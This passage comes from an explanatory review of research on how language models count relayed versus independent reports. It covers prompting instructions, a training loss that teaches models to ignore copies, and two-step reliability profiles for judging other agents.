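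GPT-6 Luna improved for a different reason. Without the instruction, it often ignored the reports and repeated the prior probability. At zero correlation, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 points to 25, but Luna gave the answer that following the instruction would produce in only 165 of 744 cases. In 164 of those, that answer was the prior. The instruction seems to have led Luna to use some of the evidence, but not to count sources correctly. At the other correlations, it brought no clear improvement.

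Checking whether a model obeys an instruction to count each source once is therefore a poor way to decide whether to use the instruction. Shao and colleagues recommend asking the model questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the Brier scores. This need not be expensive, since their whole study cost $0.43 for Luna and $80.06 for Opus.

A gentler instruction, without numbers, said that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. This instruction did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models. But at a correlation of 1, where Haiku most needed help, it reduced Haiku's squared error by less than a tenth as much as the blunt instruction did.

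The results for Opus and Sol come from prompts that state the exact correlation, which real documents never do. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld that figure and described the dependence in words. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. These lower scores don't show a failure of reasoning, because no reasoner could match the exact answer every time without the missing numbers. But the near-perfect scores on the original prompts measure only how well the models calculate with a known dependence, not how well they can estimate one.

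### Training a model to ignore relays

Prompting relies on the abilities a model already has. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to use a claim's lineage. In one of their examples, the prior probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who has made eight correct measurements and two incorrect ones, checks the valve and records that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and also records that it is open, without measuring anything.

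The training needs a correct answer for every such transcript. Huang and colleagues first treat every level of reliability as equally likely for a source, then update on its track record. If a source has made *c* correct and *w* incorrect measurements, its next observation has a likelihood ratio of (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1). Adding one to each count prevents a source with a single correct measurement from being treated as infallible.

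Ava's ratio is 9/3, or 3, which raises the probability that the valve is open from 65% to 85%. Cleo's report leaves it at 85%. Ben has five correct measurements and one incorrect, for a ratio of 6/2. If he had checked the valve himself and found it open, the probability would have risen to 94%.

With at most one observation per source, the correct log-odds are

*t* = log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ *x*ₛ log((*c*ₛ + 1) / (*w*ₛ + 1))

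Here π is the prior probability, and *x*ₛ is +1 if source *s* observed "yes" and −1 if it observed "no". The sum runs over observations, not reports, so relayed reports add nothing. A second observation by the same source adds less than the first. If Ava checked the valve twice and found it open both times, her combined ratio would be 7.5 instead of 9, because both checks would be weaker evidence if she were less reliable than her record suggests.

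#### The loss function

Ordinary training would show the model many transcripts one at a time and correct its probability for each. Huang and colleagues also compare the model's answers to related transcripts. They write *z* for the model's score, which is its log-odds as measured by how strongly it favours "YES" over "NO" as its next word. Let *z*₀ be the score for a transcript with one observation, *z*ᵣ the score after relays of that observation, *z*ₙ the score after a new observation, and *z*ᵣₙ the score after the relays and then the new observation. The correct scores for the *z*₀ and *z*ₙ transcripts are *t*₀ and *t*ₙ. The model's scores for two new observations presented in opposite orders are *z*₁₂ and *z*₂₁.

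| Requirement | Quantity that should be zero | Part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Relays leave the answer unchanged | *z*ᵣ − *z*₀ and *z*ᵣₙ − *z*ₙ | *L*(relay) |
| New evidence moves the answer by the right amount, whatever came before | (*z*ᵣₙ − *z*ᵣ) − (*t*ₙ − *t*₀) | *L*(update) |
| The order of presentation makes no difference | *z*₁₂ − *z*₂₁ | *L*(order) |

The loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is

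*L* = *L*(answer) + 4 *L*(relay) + 2 *L*(update) + *L*(order)

*L*(answer) is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It averages −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)], where *p* is the correct probability and *q* is the model's, and is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The other three parts average a penalty on the differences in the table. The penalty on a difference *u* is *u*²/2 when |*u*| is at most 0.25, and 0.25(|*u*| − 0.125) otherwise, so a few large errors can't dominate the training. *L*(relay) also covers transcripts that add a copied or irrelevant report, and *L*(update) includes two further comparisons with pairs of new observations. A model that gave the correct log-odds for every transcript would satisfy all the requirements, so they don't conflict.

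#### What the training achieved

Huang and colleagues trained each model three times with this loss and three times with *L*(answer) alone, using the same 4,000 groups of related transcripts. They then tested both versions on new material. The errors are in natural log-odds, where an increase of 1 raises a credence of 50% to 73%.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B, answers only | Qwen3-4B, full loss | Phi-4-mini, answers only | Phi-4-mini, full loss |
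|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Distinction between a copy and a new observation (ideal: 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The full loss reduced drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi, and reduced errors in responding to new evidence by 41% and 44%, respectively. The test was reasonably demanding because training chains had at most three relays and each relay in the test quoted the model's own previous probability.

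A model could also eliminate drift by ignoring everything after the first report, but the last row of the table rules this out. It compares transcripts in which a report has the same author and outcome but either relays an earlier observation or announces a new one. Models trained on answers alone responded to the two almost identically, whereas after the full training the difference in their responses was more than three quarters of the correct size. Their errors on single new observations stayed about the same, at 0.40 for Qwen with either loss, so the full training made the models less sensitive to copies but not to new evidence.

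In a check with one Qwen model, the relay requirement alone reduced drift about as much as the full loss. But it left the error in response to new evidence at 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the full loss, so the other requirements contribute too. Part of the full loss's advantage over training on answers alone may come from extra training data, since it used 13 versions of each transcript instead of seven.

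Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which people repeat a model's answer back to it, and more people do so when the model is confident. After three rounds, they added a new observation. The full training reduced three measures of error by 65 to 77% for Qwen and 79 to 91% for Phi.

The models learned which reports to ignore better than they learned how much weight to give the rest. On tests with new subjects and source names, errors in response to new evidence fell by 69% for Qwen and 82% for Phi. On tests with prior probabilities and track records that had not appeared in training, those errors fell by only 11% and 14%, and the models' probabilities were slightly less accurate than after training on answers alone.

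### What training on faithful relays leaves out

In all these transcripts, each report's author truthfully names the report they cite or says they made a new measurement without seeing any other report. Huang and colleagues did not test how their models cope when this lineage is missing or false. They point out that a relay mislabelled as a new observation would count twice, while a new observation mislabelled as a relay would be lost.

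Even honest agents may damage the record. Cao and Dou had chains of five identical models pass on a record with each claim, and at each stage 84 to 94% of the outputs preserved the received record completely and correctly. If failures at different stages were independent, only about 60% of records would survive all five stages intact. A model trained to rely on lineage would then often receive a faulty record.

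The relays in the training data are also faithful. Cleo always records what Ava recorded, so leaving the answer unchanged is correct. With careless relays, it would be a serious mistake. Suppose the engineer's report in the earlier pump example passes through eight relays, each of which reverses the message 5% of the time. By the relay formula, the agent's credence should fall from 68% to 20%, but a model that had learned Huang and colleagues' lesson perfectly would stay at 68%.

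Their method therefore teaches models not to count copies, but it does not teach them to discount claims from unreliable relays. It even discourages such a discount, because any fall in confidence after a relay adds to the loss. The experiment also used only yes-or-no statements, and the models had only about four billion parameters. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Schuster and colleagues, which also dealt with copies. It used matching texts with and without a repeated claim to train away the effect of repetition.

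The same loss could in principle teach models the missing discount. The relay requirement would change from "no movement" to "the movement that the relay formula predicts", and the transcripts would have to include each relay's error rate or examples of its past mistakes. A brief literature search found no study that trains models this way, only studies that test whether models discount unreliable advice.

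*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models four-option multiple-choice questions and told them which option a predictor had chosen and how often the predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its choice carries no information. One that is right 0% of the time is always wrong. Both models shifted substantially towards the predicted option in both cases, and they shifted further when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%. The models struggled to discount a single adviser whose exact reliability was stated, and a claim passed through several hands requires the same judgement at every step.

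### Learning whom to believe

An agent that doesn't know how reliable another agent is can try to judge this from past exchanges. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models learn to do this by themselves. They gave small models a question, answers from two other agents, and a record of five earlier questions those agents had answered. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

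Accuracy rose, but not because the models had learned to use the agents' records. Zhou and colleagues showed this by reversing the agents' roles at test time, so that the one with the good record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when Qwen2.5-3B could read the agents' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics and rose slightly in programming, because it was evaluating the current answers rather than the agents who gave them. It didn't evaluate those answers very independently, however, and its accuracy fell to 49% in mathematics and 32% in programming when both agents were wrong.

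Their solution splits the task in two. The model first sees only the past exchanges and writes a profile of each agent's reliability. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the past exchanges. Because the model writes the profiles before it sees the new answers, it can't decide whom to trust by picking the answer it likes best. During training, it gets one reward for naming the most reliable agent and another for answering correctly.

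The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy when it saw the other agents' answers without their reasoning:

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One step, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| One step, extra reward for naming the reliable agent | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| Two steps, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two steps, extra reward for naming the reliable agent | 81.1% | 89.2% |

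The extra reward helped only when the steps were separate. When they were combined, the model could name the right agent from the current answers without learning anything from the record, and its final answers got worse. When the agents' reasoning was included, the two-step method with both rewards reached 100% on both subjects.

Larger models benefited from the two steps without any training. In a harder test, one of four agents was always right and the other three gave plausible arguments containing deliberate errors. When the agents' reasoning was visible, Gemini 3 Pro answered 87.8% of 90 general knowledge and reasoning questions correctly without the record and 98.9% with profiles. DeepSeek V3.2 improved from 80.0% to 91.1%. The method helped less when the other agents were honest models of varying quality, and it sometimes lowered accuracy. On 40 science questions, Gemini 3 Flash fell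 from 92.5% to 85.0%, which is three fewer correct answers.

The models did use the profiles. When Zhou and colleagues again made the agent with the good record give wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. They acknowledge that this reliance is also the method's main danger, because an agent that has earned trust may later fail or come under somebody else's control.

Each agent in these experiments worked out its own answer, so no claims were relayed. But a profile could also help an agent roughly discount claims that passed through a chain of relays. If an agent compares a newsletter's past stories with what turned out to be true, the newsletter's record will reflect its sources' mistakes as well as its own. The agent can then discount the next story without knowing how many hands it passed through, as long as the newsletter keeps getting its stories in the same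 way.

An agent that relies on profiles can still count the same evidence twice, though. Two newsletters that copy the same careful engineer will both get good profiles, and neither profile will show that they share a source.
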